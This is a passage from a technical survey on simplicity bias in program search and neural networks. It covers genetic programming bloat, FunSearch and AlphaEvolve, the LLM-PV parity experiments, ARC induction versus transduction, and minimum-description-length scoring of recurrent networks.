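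Other ways of generating random formulas have no such bias. Brodsky and Pippenger, in *The Boolean Functions Computed by Random Boolean Formulas*, study processes that start from the inputs, usually with their negations and the constants 0 and 1. Each round joins random formulas from the previous round with a fixed connective. If the connective is a majority vote of three, a theorem by Savický implies that all 2^128 functions of seven bits become equally likely in the limit. If it is XOR, the process can reach only 256 functions of seven bits, and these become equally likely, so parity is as probable as "copy the first bit". A process that Valiant studied ends with all the probability on a single function, which tests whether at least half of the inputs are 1.

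The shape of the formulas probably explains much of the difference. These processes put every leaf at the same depth, whereas a uniformly random tree usually has leaves close to its root, where they can make the rest of the formula irrelevant. The bias of random code therefore depends on how one draws it, just as the bias of random networks depended on the type of unit and the spread of the weights.

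### Why evolved programs grow

Genetic programming is the classical form of evolutionary program search. It changes programs, usually represented as trees, by mutation and by crossover, which swaps branches between two programs. Early users were puzzled that programs kept growing without getting better. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018) defines this problem, known as bloat, as "program growth without (significant) return in terms of fitness". *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming* (Banzhaf and Bakurov, 2024) reports that in long runs, the overwhelming majority of the code had no effect on what the program did.

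Banzhaf and Bakurov review several explanations for bloat. Langdon and Poli argue that once the search stops finding improvements, it drifts among programs that perform as well as the current best, and far more of these are long than short. Other researchers argue that useless code protects a program from crossover, which usually does damage. A swap inside a useless branch changes nothing, so programs with more useless code have more intact offspring. Another explanation is that crossover produces many very short programs that can't solve the task, and selection then favours the longer ones. Tackett found that growth was proportional to the strength of selection and that bloat disappeared when selection ignored fitness.

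If the counting explanation is right, bloat and simplicity bias have a common cause. Simple functions are common among random trees because many long formulas compute them. As a search drifts among those formulas, bloat removes its preference for short code, but the search may still favour simple functions.

Banzhaf and Bakurov also recover shorter programs from bloated ones. Their method records the output of every branch on the training inputs and replaces large branches with the smallest ones that give the same outputs. On five datasets, the evolved trees contained much smaller trees that behaved the same way. The method compares branches only on the training inputs, so a simplified program could differ from the original on new inputs.

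The usual way to prevent bloat is a length penalty. In the version that John Koza suggested, which *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (2012) describes, selection uses

fitness − c × size

and the difficulty is choosing c. The minimum description length principle suggests a value. Suppose that fitness is the number of correct rows out of 64, so that pointing out one wrong row takes 6 bits. If a tree can use two connectives, seven inputs and their negations, there are 16 symbols and each node takes 4 bits. An extra node is then worth having if it corrects at least two thirds of a row on average, so c should be about 0.67. With a much smaller c, the tree can grow to fit errors in the data. With a much larger one, a constant function wins. According to the survey, a fixed c gives only partial control over average size, and some methods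 adjust it during the run.

Other methods cap the size or depth of a program, or use length only to break ties between equally fit programs. Tie-breaking never sacrifices training accuracy, so it would not stop a program from growing to fit mislabelled examples.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Newer systems use a language model to write the mutations. FunSearch, from Google DeepMind, evolves programs that construct mathematical objects or make decisions such as how to pack boxes. It scores each program only on its results, such as the size of the set it builds (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*).

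Length matters only when FunSearch chooses which earlier programs to show the model in the next prompt. It groups programs that have identical scores on every test input, then picks a group, with a preference for high scores. Within the group, it picks a program with a probability proportional to

exp(−d/T)

where d measures how much longer the program is than the shortest in its group, on a scale from 0 to 1, and T is a constant. If T is 1, the shortest program is at most 2.7 times as likely as the longest. Under Solomonoff's prior, a difference of two bits would already matter more. The preference applies to every prompt, though, and a run uses around a million samples, so its effect can build up.

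Romera-Paredes and colleagues write that FunSearch implicitly encourages concise programs and, in a loose sense, looks for solutions with low Kolmogorov complexity. Much of this bias probably comes from searching for programs rather than for the objects themselves. One set that FunSearch found contains 237,984 vectors of 24 entries each. Listing them would take about nine million bits, but the program that generates them has only a few lines. The set is therefore simple, although a much shorter program for it may exist.

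Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report that AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, evolves up to hundreds of lines of code, compared with 10 to 20 for FunSearch. The user supplies the scoring function. Novikov and colleagues mention program simplicity only as an example of an optional criterion, which separate language model calls can grade.

Length can also help to keep the stored programs varied. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of the properties that AlphaEvolve balances against performance for this purpose. This use of length does not favour short programs, because the database can keep a long program that differs from the short ones. Google Cloud's user guide *Context and prompt configuration* suggests code length as a secondary score where readability matters, and states that AlphaEvolve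 can shrink files by up to 50% without loss of performance. If so, a score based on performance alone can leave a lot of unnecessary code in place.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) measured program length in 121 runs of four similar systems, with 100 iterations per run. On mathematical tasks, the final best program was a median of 1.33 times as long as the starting program and had 1.70 times as many numeric constants. On competitive programming tasks, where the starting programs were already long, both ratios stayed at about 1.0.

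This growth is modest, but on the mathematical tasks the best program was typically only six generations from the starting one. Some of the added code was presumably useful, since scores also rose. The researchers also found that about 30% of all added lines were exact copies of lines the search had deleted earlier, so much of the editing went back and forth instead of steadily shortening or lengthening the code.

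Programs could overfit without getting longer. Pelleriti and colleagues re-scored the competitive programming solutions on hidden tests and found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. The most common edit in the whole dataset was adjusting numeric constants, which can tailor a program to its tests without adding a line. Counting lines would not detect this, but measuring description length with every digit included would detect some of it.

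### A preference learned from human code

A language model gives every program a probability, as Solomonoff's prior does. If the model generates a program p with probability q(p), the search needs about 1/q(p) attempts to find it, and −log2 q(p) is the length of p in bits in a code built from the model's probabilities. Uniform sampling of eight-character strings would need about 7 × 10^16 attempts to find "sum(x)%2", which corresponds to 56 bits. If a model generates it once in a thousand attempts, its length in the model's code is about 10 bits. A program that is common in the model's training data can therefore be short in this code even if its text is long.

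Singhal and colleagues' method, LLM-PV, uses a language model as a proposal distribution in this way. A later section compares it with trained networks. In one run, where the task was to recognise prime numbers from labelled examples, the model first proposed rules about digits, then rules about remainders, and finally the Miller–Rabin test, a standard fast primality test. A program that tries every possible divisor fits on one line of Python, while Miller–Rabin takes several, so length-first enumeration would have reached the divisor method first. Levin search could reach Miller–Rabin first, because that test runs far faster on large numbers.

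The guarantee also changes, because the model's prompt contains training examples and so its proposals are not fixed before the data arrive. LLM-PV therefore picks the proposal with the fewest errors on held-out examples. If one of k candidates gets all m held-out examples right, its true error is at most ln(k/δ)/m with probability at least 1 − δ, regardless of its length. For 1,000 candidates, 100 held-out examples and 95% confidence, this bound is about 10%.

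The model was trained by gradient descent on a vast amount of human code, so its proposals reflect what people write, along with any biases that gradient descent added. Romera-Paredes and colleagues see this as an advantage over genetic programming, because the model naturally writes code that resembles human code. But people rarely write the shortest possible code. A trained network also supplies most of the inductive bias in this kind of program search, so comparing it with neural networks doesn't compare two independent methods.

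Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, isolated a language model's tendencies by removing selection. They asked the model to mutate a small program that steers an agent around a grid, accepted any valid result, and repeated this for 300 steps. One experiment used 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs. They reduced every program to a skeleton, which keeps the control flow but ignores details such as whether the agent turns left or right.

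In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the mutations led back to a skeleton that had already appeared, so at most about 20 of the 300 steps produced a new structure. Random mutation from classical genetic programming did not converge in a comparable way. The rate varied with the model and the wording, but convergence occurred in all conditions. This is strong evidence of an inductive bias towards certain structures, but Gurkan and colleagues measured how often structures recurred, not how short they were, so the favoured structures need not be the shortest.

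### Short in which language?

How short a program is depends on the programming language. The XOR of two bits needs four leaves in a formula of ANDs and ORs, but only two if the language includes XOR. For 7-bit parity, nesting the four-leaf formula takes 52 leaves, while a formula with XOR takes seven. Libraries shorten ordinary code in the same way, and with a suitable one, the Miller–Rabin test takes a single call.

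The usual reply is the invariance theorem. A program in one language can run in another if we put an interpreter in front of it, so the Kolmogorov complexities in the two languages differ by at most a constant. The constant hardly matters for long enough data. But an interpreter can easily take thousands of bits, while the full truth table of a Boolean function with 7 input bits takes only 128, so the constant can be much larger than the programs being compared.

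Sterkenburg points out that for any two fixed languages, the difference in complexity per symbol vanishes as strings get longer, but if we fix the string first, we can choose languages that make the difference as large as we like. For example, if someone added a one-character command to Python that prints a particular coin-flip table, that table would be simpler than "copy the first bit".

He also doubts that simplicity contributes anything to Solomonoff's theory. The theory's main achievement is a predictor that converges to the right predictions on every computable pattern. The proof requires only that every hypothesis has some positive weight, not that shorter programs get more. One can even define the same family of priors without mentioning program length, as weighted averages of all the hypotheses, with any computable weights. The weights do affect how much the learner can lose. If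 a hypothesis has weight 2^−20, the learner loses at most 20 bits more than it would by predicting with that hypothesis, whether its program is short or long. Giving the large weights to short programs helps only if the true hypothesis is likely to have a short program.

Defenders of the theory treat Solomonoff's prior as what he called a "gold standard". Nobody can compute it, but a real method can come closer by running more programs for longer, and would reach it with unlimited resources. On this view, progress in machine learning might be a gradual approach to Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg replies that every computable method counts as an approximation for some choice of universal machine, so the advice to approximate the ideal doesn't rule out any of them. A defender could argue that some machines are more natural than others, and that a language with a command for an arbitrary table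 is not a serious candidate. Sterkenburg leaves open whether such an argument could succeed, but it would look like an argument for a particular inductive bias, which a universal method was supposed to make unnecessary.

Sterkenburg applies the same criticism to neural networks. Mingard and colleagues noted a qualitative similarity between learning with their networks and Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg considers the match between the networks' prior and LZ complexity interesting and possibly significant, but he sees little use, or even meaning, in calling this prior a proxy for a universal one. He thinks that once the bias has been identified, the remaining task is to find out which kinds of data it suits.

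This criticism weakens general claims about simplicity more than it weakens program search in practice. The Occam bound for enumeration holds in any language, as long as one chooses the language before seeing the data. The choice of language is then an explicit part of the inductive bias. A short program in ordinary Python is some evidence that a rule is simple, because Python's designers did not have that rule in mind. An equally short program in a language made for the task is weaker evidence, since the language's designer may have built part of the answer into it. FunSearch has a mild form of this problem. People usually write the skeleton around the function it evolves, so a ten-line result can depend on much more code.

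## Which learns a short rule from fewer examples?

When a rule takes only a few lines of code, a language model that writes programs can find it from 200 examples, while a network trained on 100,000 may still do no better than chance. Singhal and colleagues found this in the most direct comparison so far. But their tasks suit code, and most of the rules had probably appeared in the language model's training data. In a comparison on visual puzzles that used the same pretrained network for both methods, the results were much closer.

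### Five programs and 200 examples

LLM-PV, the method that Singhal and colleagues propose, splits 200 labelled examples into two halves:

1. A prompt shows the language model 100 examples and asks for a concise Python function that fits them. The function may not be a trainable model.
2. The model answers up to five times. An interpreter runs the programs, and LLM-PV drops duplicates and any that fail.
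3. LLM-PV scores the remaining programs on the other 100 examples and keeps the one with the fewest errors.

The model doesn't receive these scores, so later proposals can't build on earlier ones. Program length doesn't affect selection either. Any preference for short code comes from the word "concise" in the prompt and from the model's tendencies.

Singhal and colleagues tried the method on thirteen yes-or-no tasks. For comparison, they trained three language-model architectures with 1 to 1.7 billion weights on the same 200 examples, both from scratch and from pretrained weights (fine-tuning). They balanced the two labels, so guessing scores about 50%.

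### Why gradients give little information about parity

One of the tasks is the parity of ten bits at unknown positions among 100. There are N ≈ 1.7 × 10^13 ways to choose the positions, so specifying one takes 44 bits. Each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong choices, so 60 examples would almost certainly leave only the right one, though the learner still has to find it.

Any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all inputs. A guess with nine of the ten positions right is therefore no better than a coin flip, so a learner that improves its guess in small steps gets no sign that it is close.

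Singhal and colleagues turn this into a lower bound for gradient training, using standard results. They assume that the learner uses each example once and sees only one coordinate of its gradient, rounded to b bits. To get the error down to 25% with probability at least 5/6, whatever the positions, the learner then needs a number of examples of at least the order of

√N / 2^b

The square root comes from a trade-off between how many averages the learner takes and how accurate they are. An average over t examples has a random error of about 1/√t. Because parities are uncorrelated, at most about t of the N possible parities can shift any one average by more than that, so the learner needs about N/t averages to cover all N. The proof shows that q rounded gradients provide no more information than about q × 2^b averages, each as accurate as an average over q × 2^b examples. So q × 2^b must be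 at least about N / (q × 2^b), which means it must be at least about √N.

The bound depends heavily on gradient precision. Ignoring constant factors, it requires about 2 million examples for ten positions with 1-bit gradients, 16,000 with 8-bit gradients and about 60 with 16-bit gradients. The fine-tuning runs used 16-bit numbers, so the bound can't explain why they failed with 200 examples. Real training also reuses examples and changes all the weights at once, which the proof excludes.

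For the parity of all 100 bits, N is 1 and the bound is trivial, because a learner could have that single answer built in. Networks failed on this task too. A better explanation for this failure is the sensitivity of parity, which makes it an unlikely function for a network.

### Results on inputs of length 100

The trained and fine-tuned networks scored between 48.6% and 54.3% on the four parity tasks. LLM-PV reached 100% on ten of the thirteen tasks when it used GPT-5-Thinking, a 2025 OpenAI model, as the proposer and let it run code while working on a proposal.

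| Task | Best trained or fine-tuned network | Genetic algorithm | GPT-5 labels inputs directly, with tools | LLM-PV with GPT-5, no tools | LLM-PV with GPT-5 and tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of all bits | 52.2 | 49.8 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Parity of the first half | 51.3 | 52.5 | 88 | 51.1 | 100 |
| Parity of 3 random bits | 54.3 | 47.0 | 75 | 50.1 | 100 |
| Parity of 10 random bits | 51.3 | 54.0 | 79 | 50.4 | 100 |
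| Contains a fixed pattern (first) | 61.5 | 51.1 | 51 | 78.4 | 100 |
| Contains a fixed pattern (second) | 59.4 | 49.7 | 51 | 64.7 | 100 |
| Palindrome | 51.6 | 87.1 | 91 | 50.0 | 100 |
| Balanced brackets of two kinds | 52.7 | 51.9 | 59 | 79.9 | 100 |
| Parity after a cellular-automaton step | 50.8 | 48.6 | 46 | 50.2 | 100 |
| Prime number | 58.9 | 51.7 | 62 | 52.9 | 100 |
| Prime after adding 47 | 60.3 | 53.5 | 56 | 64.0 | 80.6 |
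| Graph with many separate parts | 65.7 | 49.3 | 51 | 51.0 | 96.9 |
| Parity of the SHA-256 hash | 51.2 | 49.0 | 46 | 50.2 | 50.1 |

The first column favors the networks because it reports the best of six models, and Singhal and colleagues chose the fine-tuning settings by test performance. Even so, the networks missed easy partial rules. All the numbers in the primality task end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so the last digit does little to identify primes. But about a third of the composite numbers with those endings are divisible by 3, so testing only for divisibility by 3 would score about 67%, compared with 58.9% for the best network.

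SHA-256 is a cryptographic function that scrambles its input into 256 bits, and no method could predict the parity of those bits. A Python program for this rule is short because a standard library computes the hash. If the model had proposed that program, the held-out examples would have confirmed it almost at once. But the labels look random, so they give no hint of the program.

The networks did better on short inputs. The best network trained from scratch scored 97.5% on the second pattern task at length 20, but only 55.1% at length 100. A separate experiment tested length generalisation, or accuracy on inputs longer than any seen in training. Networks trained on 200 examples of length 10 often did well at that length, but their accuracy fell towards 50% as inputs grew to length 100. LLM-PV stayed at 100% on pattern matching and on the parity of three random bits. A program that loops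 over its input works at any length, whereas the networks' training data had no positions beyond the tenth.

Networks still failed to generalize when given more data. Singhal and colleagues trained a smaller model, with 75 million weights, on 100,000 examples for 1,000 passes. On the parity of ten random bits, it got 99.8% of the training examples right but only 50.7% of new ones. With that much data, the Occam bound guarantees 99.5% accuracy for a search that tries programs in order of length. With 200 examples, the bound guarantees nothing for this task, so the theory doesn't predict LLM-PV's success.

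The one exception was the cellular-automaton task at length 20, where the small model reached 99.9% on new inputs. At length 25 its score fell to 50.3%. The 100,000 examples cover about a tenth of all 20-bit strings but only 0.3% of all 25-bit strings, so the model may have needed to see a large share of the possible inputs. Even at length 20, it scored only 53.9% on the parity of ten bits.

Singhal and colleagues also varied the learning rate and batch size, but this made no difference to the results on ten-bit parity. They did not vary weight decay, which drives the late generalisation in modular addition. A network designed for these tasks, or one trained with stronger weight decay, might do better.

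### Where the advantage comes from

The genetic algorithm in the table is also a program search, with an explicit simplicity bias. It evolves Boolean formulas built from the input bits with NOT, XOR, AND and OR, and scores them by training accuracy minus a small penalty for size. The parity of ten bits needs only ten leaves and nine XORs in this language. But there are 1.7 × 10^13 sets of positions to choose from, and a run scores at most about 40,000 formulas. A formula with nine correct positions scores no better than chance, so selection can't favor formulas that are partly correct. The genetic algorithm fails on parity for much the same reason as gradient descent. Pattern matching is also hard to express in this language, because it has no loops and a formula has to check each position separately.

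So searching over code with a length penalty is not enough. LLM-PV makes only five proposals, so they have to be very good. Singhal and colleagues prove a guarantee under which five attempts give a 97.5% chance of at least one accurate program only if each attempt succeeds at least 52% of the time. Most of the search must therefore happen before the model submits a program.

In the logs for ten-bit parity, the model treated every example as a linear equation in which the unknowns are 0 or 1 and sums count only as odd or even. With 100 examples, this gives 100 equations in 100 unknowns, which standard elimination solves in a fraction of a second. On average about one wrong solution also fits, and held-out examples can easily rule it out. In effect, the model recognised the type of problem and ran a specialised learning algorithm for it, which required no preference for short programs.

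The cellular-automaton task took more exploration. Each new bit is the XOR of its left neighbour with the OR of itself and its right neighbour, and the label is the parity of the new string. The model first tried plain parity and then a linear rule, and both failed. It then tested features such as the first and last bits and the number of times a 0 precedes a 1, until it found an XOR of such features that fitted every example. The rule does reduce to a simple form like this, the parity of the last bit plus the number of places where a 0 comes just before a 1.

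Without tools, GPT-5-Thinking found only one of the thirteen rules exactly. When Singhal and colleagues gave the model tools but asked it to label new inputs directly, it did well on parity and palindromes but not on most other tasks. They used only 100 test inputs for this, so scores between about 40% and 60% are consistent with guessing. Two general-purpose machine-learning agents that used the same model with tools stayed near chance on most tasks. Those agents return trained predictors, so their results support Singhal and colleagues' view that asking for an explicit rule matters.

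The results also depend on the proposer. Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro with tools solved eight tasks perfectly but scored only 52.9% on the cellular automaton. The three open models that Singhal and colleagues tried, all without tools, solved at most one task each.

A more serious problem for the comparison is the proposer's prior training. Parity, palindromes, balanced brackets and primality tests are standard programming exercises, and GPT-5-Thinking's training data presumably included many solutions to them. The networks trained from scratch were given only the labelled strings. The fine-tuned networks had already been trained on some code, but they were much smaller and could output only a label. LLM-PV needs few examples of the new task partly because its language model has already been trained on an enormous amount of other text.

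This knowledge seems to help less when the task is to add 47 before testing for primality. The change adds three characters to the program but makes the rule much less familiar. Accuracy fell from 100% to 80.6%, and ranged from 77.9% to 86.7% when Singhal and colleagues reworded the prompt. The model was not limited to recalling well-known programs, though, because it found the exact cellular-automaton rule, which was also unusual.

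LLM-PV's advantage disappeared on ordinary tables of data. Singhal and colleagues used five datasets, including one on income and one on chess endgames, with 100 examples for training and 100 for validation. LLM-PV averaged 80.7% across them, compared with 81.2% for TabPFN, a network pretrained for tables, and 79.4% for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The researchers had rescaled and shifted every column at random so that the language model wouldn't recognise the data. This also removed much of the information the model could have used about the columns. Income may also have no short exact rule, which would leave little benefit in searching for an exact program. The experiment doesn't show which of these explains the result.

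### Writing a program or predicting the answer

A cleaner test of writing code against predicting the answer directly would start both methods from the same pretrained network. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) did this with ARC, a collection of visual puzzles by François Chollet. Each puzzle typically shows two to five pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then apply the same change to a new grid.

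Li and colleagues started both models from an 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and, in the main experiments, trained both on the same synthetic puzzles. A language model generated these puzzles by remixing 100 to 160 handwritten programs. The induction model writes many Python programs for a puzzle, keeps those that reproduce all the example pairs and runs one on the new grid. The transduction model predicts the new grid directly. It can also train further on the examples of the puzzle at hand, which is called test-time training. The combined system uses a program if any fits the examples, and a direct prediction otherwise.

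| Synthetic puzzles | Programs sampled per puzzle | Induction | Transduction | Transduction with test-time training | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000, cheaper descriptions | 2,048 | 11.1% | 13.5% | – | 19.5% |
| 100,000, better descriptions | 2,048 | 18.8% | 15.3% | – | 26.5% |
| 200,000 | 10,000 | 30.5% | 19.3% | 29.8% | 43.3% |
| 400,000 | 20,000 | 38.0% | 29.1% | 43.0% | 56.8% |

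The scores are for 400 validation puzzles with two attempts each. The order of the two approaches changed with the quality of the training data and with test-time training, so neither has a stable lead. (The last row is less evenly matched, because 100,000 of its puzzles went only to the transduction model and its test-time result also uses a reranking step.)

The two models also solved different puzzles. In the second row, the combined score implies that at most about 7.5% of the puzzles were solved by both models. When Li and colleagues retrained the models from different random starts, each type solved mostly the same puzzles as before. Whether the model writes a program or a grid therefore affects which rules it can learn, even with the same architecture and data. Li and colleagues find this surprising, since the two approaches should in theory converge with unlimited training data.

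Induction did best at counting, exact calculation and rules that combine several ideas. Transduction was better at perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) attributes induction's advantage in combining ideas to exact execution. Errors build up when one approximate step feeds into another, but not when code carries out the steps. For example, if each of five approximate steps is right 95% of the time, all five are right about 77% of the time.

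About 9% of the programs that reproduced every example pair gave the wrong output for the new grid. About half of these wrong programs were for puzzles where most of the fitting programs were right, so a majority vote would correct the error.

Induction could learn a rule from a handful of examples, but often only after trying thousands of programs. On the private test puzzles, Li and colleagues could try only a few hundred programs per puzzle, and induction scored 4% while transduction scored 18%. On the validation puzzles, with the same limit, induction scored 14% and transduction scored 32%.

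Competition results from the same year are consistent with this. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the best entries using only one approach scored around 40%, whichever it was, and all the top entries combined approaches. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that scores on it fell by a factor of 2.5 to 3 for both program synthesis and neural approaches.

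That version is now largely solved. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winning entry scored 91.25% on the private puzzles, up from 24.03% a year earlier, and that four teams passed 85%. He credits both symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation for the year's progress, so the result doesn't show which approach is better.

Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, ran both kinds of solver on ARC-AGI-2 under the same limits on hardware and time. A 4-billion-weight model that predicts grids averaged 33.1% with test-time training. A 27-billion-weight reasoning model scored 44.0% when it also wrote a program after each answer and checked it on the examples. A larger model with a program-checking tool reached 56.7%. These models differ in much more than their use of code, and the 27-billion-weight model had already scored 42.4% without a time limit.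 The programs mainly helped with the second of the two permitted answers, because a program that passed the check was usually right.

They also generated 95,993 puzzles from 12,000 short programs and added them to the grid model's training, but this did not improve on training with 1,920 real puzzles. Li and colleagues had found that more synthetic puzzles helped, so the benefit may depend on how closely the puzzles resemble real ones. Nguyen and Trinh's synthetic puzzles had larger inputs than the real ones and always used six colours.

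Two other results show how each approach performs on ARC-AGI-2 without a pretrained language model. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program search with no neural network. The search uses handwritten pattern detectors to guide the evolution of programs that compress the examples. It solved 13.3% of the public puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. Combined with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 competition, it scored 31.5% on the competition leaderboard. Nguyen and Trinh report 29.7% for a later release of NVARC alone, with a standard deviation of about two points between runs, so the search may have added little.

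On the neural side, Faisal reports 35.7% on the public leaderboard for a network with 76 million weights trained from scratch. The two scores come from different sets of puzzles, so they aren't directly comparable. But a small network without pretraining on code can evidently infer some rules from a few examples, even though similar networks fail on parity.

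## What changes when a network is scored by description length?

Program search differs from ordinary training because it writes its solutions as code and, in some versions, scores them by length. Several researchers have studied the effect of the score separately by keeping the network and changing only how it is scored. They minimise the minimum description length (MDL) score, which counts the bits needed to encode both the network and the data, instead of penalising large weights. On small artificial languages, a network that follows the exact rule gets a better MDL score than the approximate networks that ordinary training finds. But the exact network is still hard to find, because gradient descent can't minimise this score directly.

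### Writing a network in bits

Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, encode a network one unit at a time. The code starts with the number of units, then gives each unit's activation function, bias and outgoing connections. For each connection, it lists the receiving unit, the weight, and one bit for whether the signal arrives immediately or at the next time step. Each activation function has a fixed code length, which is 0 bits for a linear unit, 4 for a ReLU and 8 for a step function. The researchers chose these lengths, which are therefore part of the inductive bias, much like the choice of a programming language.

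Weights are fractions, and the code has to mark where each number ends. Take a weight of 1/10. In binary, 10 is 1010, which has four digits. The code writes four ones, a zero as a separator and then the digits, which gives 111101010. The numerator 1 becomes 101 in the same way. With a leading 1 for the plus sign, the whole weight is

1 101 111101010

or 13 bits. A weight of 0.02234 is smaller, but as a fraction it is 1117/50,000, which takes 57 bits.

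The usual penalties rank these two weights in the opposite order. L2, the weight-decay penalty, is about 20 times as large for 0.1 as for 0.02234. L1, which sums absolute values instead of squares, is also larger for 0.1.

### How a small weight can hold a lot of information

In principle, one small weight could store an entire training set. For example, 64 labels, each 0 or 1, can be written as the binary digits after the point in a single number between 0 and 1. The L2 penalty is smaller for this weight than for a weight of 1, but the fraction code needs about 260 bits for it. Listing the labels takes only 64 bits, so this kind of memorisation never shortens the description under MDL. Lan and colleagues cite a similar construction in their 2024 paper and concede that gradient descent would probably not find such weights. A more realistic danger is that training tunes many weights very precisely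 to accidents of the sample.

*Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) shows that L2 regularization is a crude form of minimum description length that assumes the same precision for every weight. In the paper's setup, a sender transmits a network's weights and errors to a receiver, and both have agreed to encode the weights using a Gaussian curve centred on zero. The number of bits needed to encode a weight depends on the height of the curve at that value and on how precisely the sender states the value. The height contributes a term proportional to the squared weight, which is the L2 penalty.

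Their alternative adds random noise to each weight and lets training adjust the amount. The sender uses random bits to pick an exact value within the noise. The receiver can recover those bits by repeating the training, so they don't count towards the description length. A weight that tolerates a lot of noise therefore takes few bits to describe. If the agreed curve has a standard deviation of 1, narrowing the noise on a weight from a standard deviation of 1 to 0.001 adds about 9 bits, while moving the weight from 0 to 1 adds only 0.7 bits. The description length changes smoothly, so gradient descent can reduce it.

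In *Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability* (1997), Jürgen Schmidhuber sought a more general measure of simplicity, arguing that earlier ones lacked the power of Kolmogorov complexity. To search for simple networks, he used a measure close to Levin's, which counts running time as well as program length.

### Evolving a network from scratch

The length of a weight's fraction code doesn't change smoothly with the weight. A weight of 0.5 is 1/2 and takes 9 bits, but 0.501 is 501/1000 and takes 41. Gradient descent needs a slope to follow, so Lan, Geyer and colleagues used a genetic algorithm. They started with 125,000 random networks with no hidden units. Over 25,000 generations, mutations added and removed units and connections and changed the numerators and denominators of weights.

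One task was the language a^n b^n, in which each string is a run of a's followed by the same number of b's, as in "aaabbb". The network reads a string one symbol at a time and predicts the next symbol. After the first b, only one continuation is correct at each step, so the network must count the a's to predict perfectly.

The network evolved for a^n b^n was trained on 500 strings, none with n above 22, and was right on the next thousand lengths. It has a single hidden unit, whose value goes up by 1 for every a and down by 1 for every b. When the value returns to zero, the network predicts the end of the string. The network is so small that the researchers could prove it correct for every n, apart from a negligible error in the probabilities. They also evolved a network for adding binary numbers and proved that it works for numbers of any length. For comparison, they trained 84 configurations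 of standard recurrent networks. None reached 100% on these tasks, though the best got 99.8% on a^n b^n.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the score, because the evolved networks could also change their architecture and use other types of unit. The search also failed on a harder language, Dyck-2, which consists of correctly nested brackets of two kinds. To close the right kind of bracket, a network needs a stack, a memory that returns the most recent item first. The researchers built such a network by hand, and its total score was 147,804 bits. The best network the search found scored 148,497 bits, so the score ranked the two correctly, but the search missed the better one. The researchers suggest that half a stack may be useless, in which case no series of small improvements leads to a whole one. The genetic algorithm that searched for parity formulas had the same difficulty.

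### A perfect network with a bad L2 score

In 2024 Lan and colleagues removed the search from the comparison by fixing the architecture and setting the weights by hand. They used a small LSTM, a standard recurrent network whose gates control what enters and leaves its memory, and chose weights that make one memory cell hold the number of a's minus the number of b's. The network recognised a^n b^n for every length they tested, up to n = 1,500, and the construction works for any n.

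They also trained LSTMs of the same size by gradient descent in 3,360 configurations, varying the amount of data, the initialisation, the penalty and two other common safeguards against overfitting: early stopping and dropout, which switches off units at random during training. The best network was trained on strings up to n = 21 and was correct up to n = 72. It first failed at n = 73, where its count had drifted enough for it to accept a string with one b too few.

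The researchers calculated the scores of both networks and of many slightly altered copies. The lowest scores they found near each network were:

| Score | Near the hand-built network | Near the best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss alone | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| Training loss plus L1 (coefficient 0.1) | 250 | 16.7 |
| Training loss plus L2 (coefficient 0.1) | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| MDL | 3,920 | 5,880 |

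The hand-built network scores badly under L1 and L2 because it uses weights of 127 to hold its gates fully open or closed, which keeps the count exact. Each such weight adds 127², or 16,129, to the L2 penalty but takes only 19 bits in the fraction code. A weight like 0.387 adds only about 0.15 to the L2 penalty but takes more than twice as many bits. Weakening the penalty wouldn't solve the problem, because another network, trained without early stopping, fitted the training strings slightly better than the hand-built one and had much smaller weights, so it scores better at any penalty coefficient.

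Lan and colleagues report that the perfect network is an optimum only under MDL. To test this, they moved its weights along two random directions and looked for the lowest score on a grid of points. The perfect network had the lowest score under MDL, but another point scored lower under L1 and L2. This is weaker evidence than the table, because a random step turns almost every round weight into a long fraction. Any network with round weights would therefore tend to score lower under MDL than the points around it, whether or not it was correct. The researchers also point out that they could explore only a tiny part of the space, so a faulty network with an even better MDL score might exist.

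### Six languages

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, extended the comparison to six languages. Besides a^n b^n and Dyck-2, they used a^n b^n c^n, nested brackets of one kind (Dyck-1), nested sums such as "((1+1)+1)", and a fragment of English with sentences like "dogs think that dogs sleep". For each language, they seeded the starting population of a genetic algorithm with a network that predicts the exact probability of every next symbol, then ran the search under different scores.

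The search could change the network's architecture in the first experiment, but only its weights and biases in the second. The table gives the selected network's size in bits and its test gap, the percentage by which its loss on test strings exceeds the theoretical minimum.

| Language | MDL, free architecture | L2, free architecture | MDL, fixed architecture | L2, fixed architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
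| a^n b^n | 139 bits, 0.1% | 600 bits, 11.4% | 139 bits, 0.1% | 268 bits, 0.1% |
| a^n b^n c^n | 241 bits, 0.0% | 602 bits, 3.2% | 239 bits, 0.0% | 445 bits, 0.0% |
| Dyck-1 | 113 bits, 0.1% | 1,140 bits, 10.7% | 113 bits, 0.1% | 408 bits, 1.2% |
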